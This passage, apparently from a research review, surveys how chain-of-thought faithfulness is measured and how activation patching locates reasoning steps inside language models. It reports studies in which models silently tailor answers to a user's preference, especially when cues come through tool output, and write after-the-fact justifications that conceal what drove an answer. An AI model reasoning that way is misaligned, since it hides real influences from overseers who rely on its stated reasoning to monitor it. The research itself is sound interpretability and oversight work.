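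Part of the spread comes from how researchers measure. Young reports that three automatic classifiers, used to judge whether a chain mentions a hint, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The rate also depends on which text the classifier reads, because a reasoning model first writes its thinking and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. In 55.4 per cent of them only the thinking referred to the hint, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. Someone reading only the answers would therefore find a reference to the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88 per cent for someone reading the thinking.

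A keyword is weak evidence, though. A chain can mention that the user favours C, then argue for C at length without stating that the user's view influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only chains that state an intention to tailor the answer. Its prompts ask for an opinion, for example on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and include material that reveals the user's leanings. The material is either a plain summary or a raw source such as a string of emails. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

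All 15 open-weight models stated the intention less often when the material came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw sources. The difference between user message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These rates cover only the answers that follow the preference, so a model that rarely follows it could have a poor rate and do little harm. Gema and colleagues combine the two quantities:

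silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose chain states the intention)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of the chains behind those answers state the intention to do so, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. In every model, silent adoption was higher for tool output than for user messages, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. Some answers may match the preference by coincidence, and a chain that mentions no tailoring is then accurate. The level of silent adoption is therefore less certain than the difference between the two conditions.

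Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, with mixed results. The difference in silent adoption between user messages and tools shrank in seven models, but in four of those mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages. The difference widened in four other models.

Experiments with planted cues are easy to interpret because the researcher knows what to look for. But they only test whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. A chain of thought might mention it and then list five steps of argument that had no effect on the answer.

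### Cutting and corrupting the chain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's reasoning steps affect its answer by cutting the chain of thought short after each sentence and making the model answer from what is left. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with the full chain, it probably didn't need the chain to reach that answer.

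How much the 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, most likely because the model could already answer them without a chain. On the easiest set it scored 96 per cent with or without one, while on AQuA the chain raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent. However, answers sometimes depended heavily on the chain even when it barely improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain added only one point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

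In a second experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model write the rest. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. After the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the chain, the model calculated 6 per cent. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2. Here the written steps affected the answer. Across tasks, the results largely agreed with those from cutting the chain short.

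"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" also tested whether the chain of thought helps for reasons other than its content. Replacing the chain with a row of dots gave the model just as many tokens to compute with, but didn't improve accuracy. Rewording the chain made little difference, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on their chains less. These results are from 2023 models, which wrote about four sentences before answering.

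An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the fact may still be faithful. For example, a model that has memorized a sum might still correctly describe how it would work it out. A model might also normally use a written step but derive it again when it is missing.

The second possibility may explain a strange result in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* by Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026). They examined a common score that removes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

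score = average over all steps of | P(answer given the full chain) − P(answer given the chain without that step) |

A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful chain. In a benchmark where people had labelled chains as faithful or unfaithful, the unfaithful ones scored higher. The score's AUROC was 0.349, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Among correct answers, chains labelled faithful averaged 0.230 and those labelled as after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a missing step, while an after-the-fact justification has to stay closely tied to its answer. The labels may be wrong, since the people who assigned them couldn't see inside the network. But the same reversal occurred with planted hints, where an experiment determined the label rather than a person's judgement.

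### Swapping one step inside the network

A changed answer has a weakness of its own, which is that any damage to the chain might change it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed a task in which every edit has one particular answer that should follow from it. The prompt lists facts about invented names, and the model has to follow a path of two to six facts, or hops. A two-hop example might include these facts:

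- The guard of Blenk is Tovar.
- The rival of Tovar is Mirl.
- The rival of Sudek is Pocha.

Asked for the rival of Blenk's guard, the model should write "Step 1: Tovar", then "Step 2: Mirl", then the answer, Mirl. In the counterfactual prompt, Blenk's guard is Sudek, so the answer is Pocha. The original prompt already contains the fact about Sudek's rival, which means that the model can reach Pocha if it takes step 1 to be Sudek. The experiment then runs as follows:

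1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save its activations at the tokens where it writes "Sudek" as step 1.
2. Run it on the original prompt until it has written step 1. At one layer, replace the activations at "Tovar" with the saved ones. The text still reads "Tovar".
3. Let the model continue, and count the step as load-bearing only if the answer becomes Pocha.

This is a form of activation patching with a strict pass mark, since an answer that is merely different doesn't count.

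Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested two small open-weight models from Alibaba. In Qwen3-4B, the swap at layer 8 produced the predicted answer for 76.9 per cent of steps. Inserting the same activations at a random place in the text did so for about 11 per cent. Swaps made after the model had given its answer had no effect, as expected. Inserting a name from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that name in only 1 to 15 per cent of cases, so the model wasn't just repeating whatever the researchers inserted. The swap also stopped working by layer 20 of 36, presumably because information about the name had already reached later tokens through earlier layers.

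For comparison, they also replaced the name in the written text, which produced the predicted answer for 88.2 per cent of steps. 111 steps passed only the text-edit test, and 14 passed only the swap test.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model uses its steps. Suppose a model works out "Mirl" directly from the facts and writes "Tovar" in step 1 only because the prompt requires it to show its steps. If we change "Tovar" to "Sudek", the model may read the edited step and continue from it, so the edit creates a dependence that wasn't there before. The results partly fit this account. The gap between the tests was 20.2 points at two hops, where a direct route is easiest, and only 6.6 at six.

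The swap probably also misses some real use. A swap at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where other tokens can still read it. It also cuts off part of a name when the two names differ in length. To estimate an upper limit, the researchers replaced the relevant fact in the prompt and let the model rewrite the whole chain. Even this gave the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time, less than the text edit did. The true share of load-bearing steps in Qwen3-4B may well lie between the two figures.

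The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a load-bearing share of 54.8 per cent overall. Its share fell from 68 per cent at two hops to 30 per cent at six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that a weak model's steps become mere narration as problems get harder.

The strict pass mark could also explain why the swap score falls as problems get longer. After a swap at step 1 of a six-hop problem, the model must get five more lookups right to reach the predicted answer. Suppose every swap succeeds but each later lookup is right only 85 per cent of the time. The average pass rate over all steps would then be 93 per cent at two hops and 69 per cent at six, even though the model uses every step. The text-edit score for Qwen3-1.7B also fell as the number of hops rose, and it stayed only 9 to 19 points above the swap score, which suggests that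 errors after the edit account for some of the decline.

The experiments tested only two small models of one family on looking up made-up names, so they are weak evidence of how a large model uses its reasoning when it writes code or a legal argument. Using made-up names ensures that the model can't know the answers from training, but it also makes the written steps more useful to the model than they would be for a familiar question.

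### Edits that change what the network does

In another experiment, text edits seem to understate how much the model uses its steps. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, sums of two three-digit numbers. They put its reasoning into a standard form, which for 312 + 254 would be:

312 + 254 = 312 + 200 + 50 + 4; 312 + 200 = 512; 512 + 50 = 562; 562 + 4 = 566

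If we change 512 to 612 at the start of the third part, a model that uses the written number should continue with 662. Averaged over 256 sums and five places in the chain, the model gave the number that follows from the change only 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished total, it gave the original total instead of the changed one about half the time.

This result is weaker evidence that the model largely ignores its steps than it seems, because when Kang and colleagues let the model keep writing after the edit, it usually corrected the error. They checked 60 of these continuations by hand. The model pointed out the error and corrected it in 73 per cent of them, and carried it through to the end in only 3 per cent. In the rest it ignored the error or took an odd detour, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. Kang and colleagues read these cases as attempts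 to justify an answer the model already had. The detour doesn't quite prove this, because 325 is 500 − 175, which can be worked out without the total.

A model that checks its work will resist a false number even if it normally relies on the true one. Two further experiments suggest that something like this happens inside the network. Kang and colleagues swapped activations instead of text at the second addition, the step from 512 to 562 in our example. Swaps in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted number, while swaps in earlier or later layers mostly left the original number in place. The researchers propose that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the network then relies less on the suspect token. On this account, a swap in the middle layers comes too late to be detected but early enough to affect the result.

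They tested this by controlling the network's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. They recorded the patterns from 20 other sums without errors and imposed them on the edited runs, so that the network had to attend to the false number as it would normally attend to a true one.

| Attention during the edited run | Predicted number |
|---|---|
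| free to change | 21.1% |
| fixed to patterns from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| fixed to patterns from runs without edits | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control. It rules out that fixing the attention, with whatever pattern, is enough to produce the effect.

The same edit to the same step can make the step look mostly unused or mostly used, depending on how the network can respond. The 73 per cent is probably closer to how much the model relies on the step without interference, because information flowed as it does in ordinary runs when that figure was measured. But the experiment puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself, with a false number in the text and attention suited to a true one. The pattern was also less clear for most other steps.

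It isn't clear why text-edit scores are too high for lookups and too low for sums. Errors in sums may be easier to notice: 612 + 50 following 312 + 200 = 512 is visibly wrong within the line, while checking an invented name means going back to a list of facts. GPT-OSS-20B may also be better at catching errors than the two Qwen models. Because the scores err in different directions, we can't apply a standard correction to them.

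Other methods also give results that depend on the layer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find dictionary entries that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. They removed these shared entries and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect was large across most layers in Qwen3 models but appeared in only a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so the result of testing a single Llama layer would depend heavily on which layer was chosen. Some of the shared entries that affected the answer did not correspond to anything in the written chain.

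### Scoring only the correct answers

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane included only runs in which the model gave the right answer in the right format. This left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B but only 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. Excluding wrong answers can make a model look more faithful than it is, although it separates bad reasoning from mere failure at the task.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out the size of the distortion. For each item, let C be 1 if the model's original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let A be 1 if the model responds properly to the edit and 0 if it doesn't. The score on all items is the average of A, written E[A]. The score on correct items is the share of items with both A and C equal to 1, divided by the share with C equal to 1, or E[AC] / E[C]. The gap between the two is

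E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last step uses only the definition of covariance and the fact that E[C] is the probability of a correct answer. The formula therefore holds for any data, with no assumptions about how the model works.

Take 100 items with these results:

| | Responds properly to the edit | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
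| Original answer wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All items | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model responds properly on 70 per cent of all items, but on 83.3 per cent of the items it got right (50 of 60). The covariance between responding properly and answering correctly is 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.60 gives the gap of 13.3 points. If the model had responded properly on 70 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers, the covariance would be zero and dropping the wrong answers would not change the rate. The gap is also zero when the model gets every item right, because there are no wrong answers to drop.

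To measure the gap, Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems with linked steps. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, responded properly to 507 of 1,000 edits, or 50.7 per cent. On the 515 original problems it had answered correctly, it responded properly to 299 edits, or 58.1 per cent. The gap between the two rates is 7.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, and the two smallest could be due to chance.

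Problem difficulty could explain the gap, since a model is more likely to get an easy problem right both before and after an edit. The number of steps that the researchers could edit, a rough measure of difficulty, accounts for 42.8 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

The 7.4 points don't directly apply to edits of a model's own reasoning. Pan and Pan changed the problem, for instance by stating that the result of the third step is 12, and had the model solve the new version from scratch. "Responding properly" here means solving a second, closely related problem. A model that can solve one will tend to solve the other, whether or not it uses the reasoning it writes down. The formula applies to any test of this kind, but each test needs its own measurement of the gap.

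Researchers don't agree on which answers to score. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses only correctly answered items and calls this standard practice, citing Lanham and colleagues among others. But Pan and Pan, who checked 18 papers, report that Lanham and colleagues scored all the chains they collected. Some of the 18 papers use only correct answers for one analysis and all answers for another.

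The human labels that Angdembay and colleagues studied suggest that dropping chains with wrong answers changes how faithful the reasoning appears. Of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful, 233 led to wrong answers, so dropping these would remove more than two thirds of the unfaithful chains. Calculated from their counts, the share of chains that were faithful would rise from 74 to 86 per cent.

If the lookup experiment has a gap in the same direction, it inflates Qwen3-1.7B's result more than Qwen3-4B's, because the filter removed over half of the smaller model's problems. The true difference between the two models would then be larger than the reported one. Confirming this would require running the swaps on the failed problems too.

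### Training a model to disclose its cues

The planted-cue test can also serve as a training signal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for chains of thought that let an observer predict its answer to a different version of the question, the property called counterfactual simulatability in the previous section. Each round of training has five steps:

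1. Make pairs of questions, such as one with a planted cue and the same one without it.
2. Have the model answer both.
3. Show a second language model, the simulator, the chain and answer from the version with the cue. It has to predict the answer to the version without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain to make the role of the cue explicit, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.
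5. Train the model to make the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The training doesn't penalise the model for following a cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a partner's doughnut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B answered "no" and argued that the offence was minor. Afterwards it still answered "no", but first explained that it would otherwise have said yes and was adjusting its response to the user's view.

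A monitor that always reported "no influence" would often be right, because most cues don't change the answer. Hase and Potts therefore use a score that combines the share of real influences the monitor catches with its rate of false alarms:

G-mean = √(share of influences caught × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A monitor that catches no influences scores zero, and one that catches 12 per cent of them with 3 per cent false alarms scores 34 per cent. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On SNLI sentence pairs, the share of influences caught rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with under 3 per cent false alarms. The low false-alarm rate matters because the model could otherwise have learned to name every cue it saw as an influence. The improvement also extended to cues that the training hadn't included. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt worked much less well, although describing the test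 to the model helped somewhat.

The results were far weaker for general edits, in which a language model rewrites the question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answer also improved, so the gain on those two came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. Hase and Potts trained separately for cues and for general edits, and training for one didn't help with the other.

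This may be because disclosing a cue is a much narrower skill than explaining an answer. The model can pass the cue test by adding one accurate sentence to its chain, even if the other sentences play no part in the answer. The simulator only checks whether the chain is informative, so this method doesn't show that the model uses its steps any more than it did before. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns more generally that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not transfer to others.

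The training also failed on cues that argue against an answer. Hase and Potts marked some options with a fake programmer's comment saying the answer was incorrect, or with similar warnings. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18 per cent of the time, almost as often as cues in favour of an answer did (22 per cent). But training raised the G-mean only from 53 to 57 per cent for these cues, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour. The warnings all relied on negative words, and Hase and Potts note that language models have long had trouble with negation. They also tried discrediting an answer without negation, by attributing it to an unreliable source. Those cues hardly changed the models' answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether negation is the problem.

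## How is a reasoning step located inside the network?

Gemma may never have worked out randomNum's range, or it may have worked it out and then overridden it. To tell which, researchers would have to find where in the network the step takes place and intervene there. In the lookup experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers knew which token to target because the model had written the step down. Most steps aren't written down, so researchers have to try many sites in turn.

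### Patching one site at a time

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". If we call these the clean and the contrasting prompt, the procedure is:

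1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the contrasting prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the contrasting prompt again, but replace the activation at one site with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other site of interest.

The usual measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the contrasting run and 2 after patching. Then

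normalised effect = (patched − contrasting) / (clean − contrasting) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative effect means the patch moved the output further from the clean result. Here one site carries enough information about the landmark to close three quarters of the gap, which takes "Paris" from about a third as likely as "Rome" to about seven times as likely.

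The effects of different sites need not add up to 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation from a late layer of the clean run already reflects everything the earlier layers did. A high score at a late site may therefore mean only that the step's result passes through that site.

### Origins in causal mediation analysis

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease too.

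In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early series of OpenAI models, by treating parts of the model as mediators, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" was 3.1 per cent and that of "she" was 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in the ratio, was therefore 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

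To find the *indirect effect* through one neuron, researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". To find the *direct effect*, they changed the prompt to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers now measure the indirect effect by activation patching. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them.

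In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the method to facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored one activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single site, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks contributed much more there than attention, so Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks retrieve facts about the subject.

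### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Putting clean activations into the contrasting run tests roughly whether a site is *sufficient* to restore the clean answer. Researchers also do the opposite and put contrasting activations into the clean run, which tests roughly whether the site is *necessary* for keeping it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising, and they show that the results can differ sharply. Suppose that components A and B both feed into the output:

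| The output requires | Restore A alone | Break A alone |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | no effect, because B is still wrong | answer lost |
| either A or B | answer restored | no effect, because B still supplies it |

An experimenter who only restores activations, one component at a time, will overlook a component that has an effect only when another is also working, and one who only breaks them will overlook a component when another can do the same job. Trained networks contain both arrangements, including backup components that take over when another fails.

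These experiments don't fully support calling a site "sufficient" or "necessary". A restored site is sufficient only while the rest of the network runs normally, and only on prompts like those tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch doesn't establish the site as *the* mechanism, because another route might work equally well. It recommends patching in both directions as a practical improvement, though not a complete solution.

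### Choices that change the result

Patching can only find sites that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", contrasting it with "The Louvre is in" finds sites that process the landmark, while contrasting it with an Italian translation finds sites that respond to the language. Other sites may represent the fact that the sentence is about a location. Their activations are much the same for both landmarks, so swapping them has little effect, even if the model couldn't answer without them.

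The choice of metric also affects which sites a search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A probability metric can also miss sites that push against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the contrasting run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Their search using probability missed a head that was clearly detected using the logit difference.

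The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch only damages the computation. In the Paris example, a patch that garbled the computation until "Paris" and "Rome" were equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0. Its normalised effect would be (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25, although it added no information about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately should reveal this, because the logit of "Rome" will have fallen without a rise in the logit of "Paris".

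An experimenter can also remove an activation, without using a contrasting prompt, and see what the network then gets wrong. Setting the activation to zero is simplest, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the activation's usual level. Replacing it with its average over many inputs keeps that level and removes only what varies between those inputs. Resampling replaces it with its value from a run on another input, so the replacement is a value the network actually produces.

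These choices affect how to interpret the result on facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP measurement in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak mostly disappeared when they swapped the subject for a similar one instead. They suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways that ordinary text never does. Patching several neighbouring layers together also produced a sharper peak than adding up their separate effects. The model may still retrieve facts in its middle layers, but the evidence that retrieval is concentrated there is weaker than it first seemed.

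### Paths and approximations

A patched site affects every later component that reads from it. If patching head A changes the answer, A may act only through a later head B, or it may act directly on the answer while B adjusts the strength of the signal. *Path patching* distinguishes these cases by sending the changed activation to one chosen receiver and the original activation to the others. If the answer changes when only the final logits receive the new value, A has a direct effect.

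This precision takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them takes 144 runs per prompt. But there are 9,504 ways to pair a head with one in a later layer, and modern models have far more heads.

*Attribution patching* avoids most of these runs by estimating the effects:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − current activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, computes the gradient for every site at once, so the number of runs does not depend on the number of sites.

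Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the activation's original value and its replacement. Suppose the metric is max(0, a − 2), so the activation a has no effect until it exceeds 2. Raising a from 1 to 5 changes the metric from 0 to 3, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of zero.

A variant called *integrated gradients* averages the gradient at several points along the way. With five points, at 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5, the gradient is 0 once and 1 four times. The average is 0.8, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives 3.2, close to the true effect. Researchers can also use the fast estimate to shortlist sites, then patch only those. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) shortlisted 2,000 neurons per layer this way, then patched each of them to choose the top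 200.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small makes this prediction. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

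They worked backwards from the output by path patching. Their contrasting sentences had the same structure but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads near the end of the network that favour the right name. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to "Mary". To check whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called these heads *Name Movers*.

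Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on how well a query vector at the current token matches a key vector at each earlier one. Using path patching, the researchers found four heads in earlier layers that affect the Name Movers' queries. When they patched those paths, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads normally suppress attention to the subject of the sentence, so the researchers named them *S-Inhibition heads*. These heads take information from the second "John" and pass on the position of the first "John" and, with less effect, the name itself.

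One step earlier in the network, the researchers found heads that detect the repetition. Some attend directly from the second "John" to the first, and others detect it indirectly. The network finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the score of the right name and some that mainly act as backups.

Wang and colleagues tested this circuit in three ways. They kept the chosen heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would still have reflected that one name occurs twice. F(C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit C intact, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model.

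- **Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness** requires the two to stay close when the same set of heads K is removed from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough, and the proposed circuit contains only one. The circuit passes the test of faithfulness, but removing that copy from both leaves the model working and the circuit useless.
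- **Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each head, there should be a set K such that removing the head as well as K clearly changes the result.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. There were too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so the researchers tried random sets and whole groups of similar heads, which produced only small gaps. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference the circuit was meant to explain. A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads was about as faithful, but testing random sets was enough to show that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

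The circuit still led to a useful prediction. The right answer is the person who isn't giving the drink, but the network uses a shortcut based on which name occurs twice. If a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes before the one in which John hands over the drink, both names occur twice. On passages like this, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate stayed below 1 per cent, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The model also got most of them right, which the repetition rule doesn't explain.

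### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, mainly Llama-3-8B, do arithmetic. They found a large collection of rough rules rather than a procedure that works for numbers of any length, like the one children learn for adding and subtracting column by column, carrying or borrowing where necessary.

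One study used bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =" as prompts, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers patched in activations from another random calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", one attention head or MLP block at a time. Only a few heads affected the answer, and these bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network build up the answer. With everything else set to average values, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Patching individual neurons in those MLP blocks narrowed the MLP part of the circuit to about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total.

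The researchers then plotted how strongly each neuron responds to different pairs of numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder after division, or when the two numbers are equal. None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers below 165. Only 158 gets support from all three.

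If the model works like this, disabling the neurons for one rule should mainly affect calculations to which the rule applies. Accuracy on those calculations fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other calculations. Disabling neurons from several rules that apply to the same calculation lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

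Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 calculations that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, although the researchers had suspected they might have too few. However, those neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support than in the calculations the model got right. The difference was small, but it suggests that the model fails when its rules together give the right answer too little support, rather than when it has no rule for the case.

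The evidence for where the calculation takes place is stronger than the evidence for Nikankin and colleagues' description of it as a "bag of heuristics". People defined the types of rule, and a neuron counted as following a rule if the calculations that activated it most overlapped with those that fit the rule by more than a threshold of 0.6. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a whole number as a single token, and takes this as evidence of a structured procedure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes other work in which models seem to place numbers on a helix and add them somewhat like hours on a clock.

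These accounts may be more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could count as a heuristic about remainders or as part of a circuit for the units digit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a different task, notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. Patching neurons one by one reveals little about how they work together, which determines whether they amount to a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

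Naganna and colleagues used these neurons to investigate errors. Llama models sometimes solve a calculation in one format, such as a bare sum, but fail when it appears in a word problem or in Python code. The researchers identified the important neurons for each format and kept those common to all three. They then copied the activations of these shared neurons from a successful run into a failed run with the same numbers. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97 per cent of those in addition and subtraction.

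They conclude that the failures come from the state of shared neurons rather than from separate circuits for each format. But the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already readable, so copying them may only transfer the answer. The swap would then work equally well if the error had arisen earlier, for example when the model picked the numbers out of the word problem. The result therefore shows that these neurons can convey the right answer, but not that the error began in them.

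### How well do the methods find circuits?

Most research groups test a new method on tasks of their own choice, which makes the results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, gave them all the same tasks, models and contrasting prompts. They measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C recovers by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

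where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A perfect circuit has f = 1. Because larger circuits recover more, a method has to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them. Its score is the average distance between f and 1 across that range, so lower is better. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

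| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Simple multiple choice | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| attribution patching, whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| attribution patching, connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| the same with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

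Choosing individual connections works far better than choosing whole components, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. The scores also get worse as the tasks become more like real exam questions.

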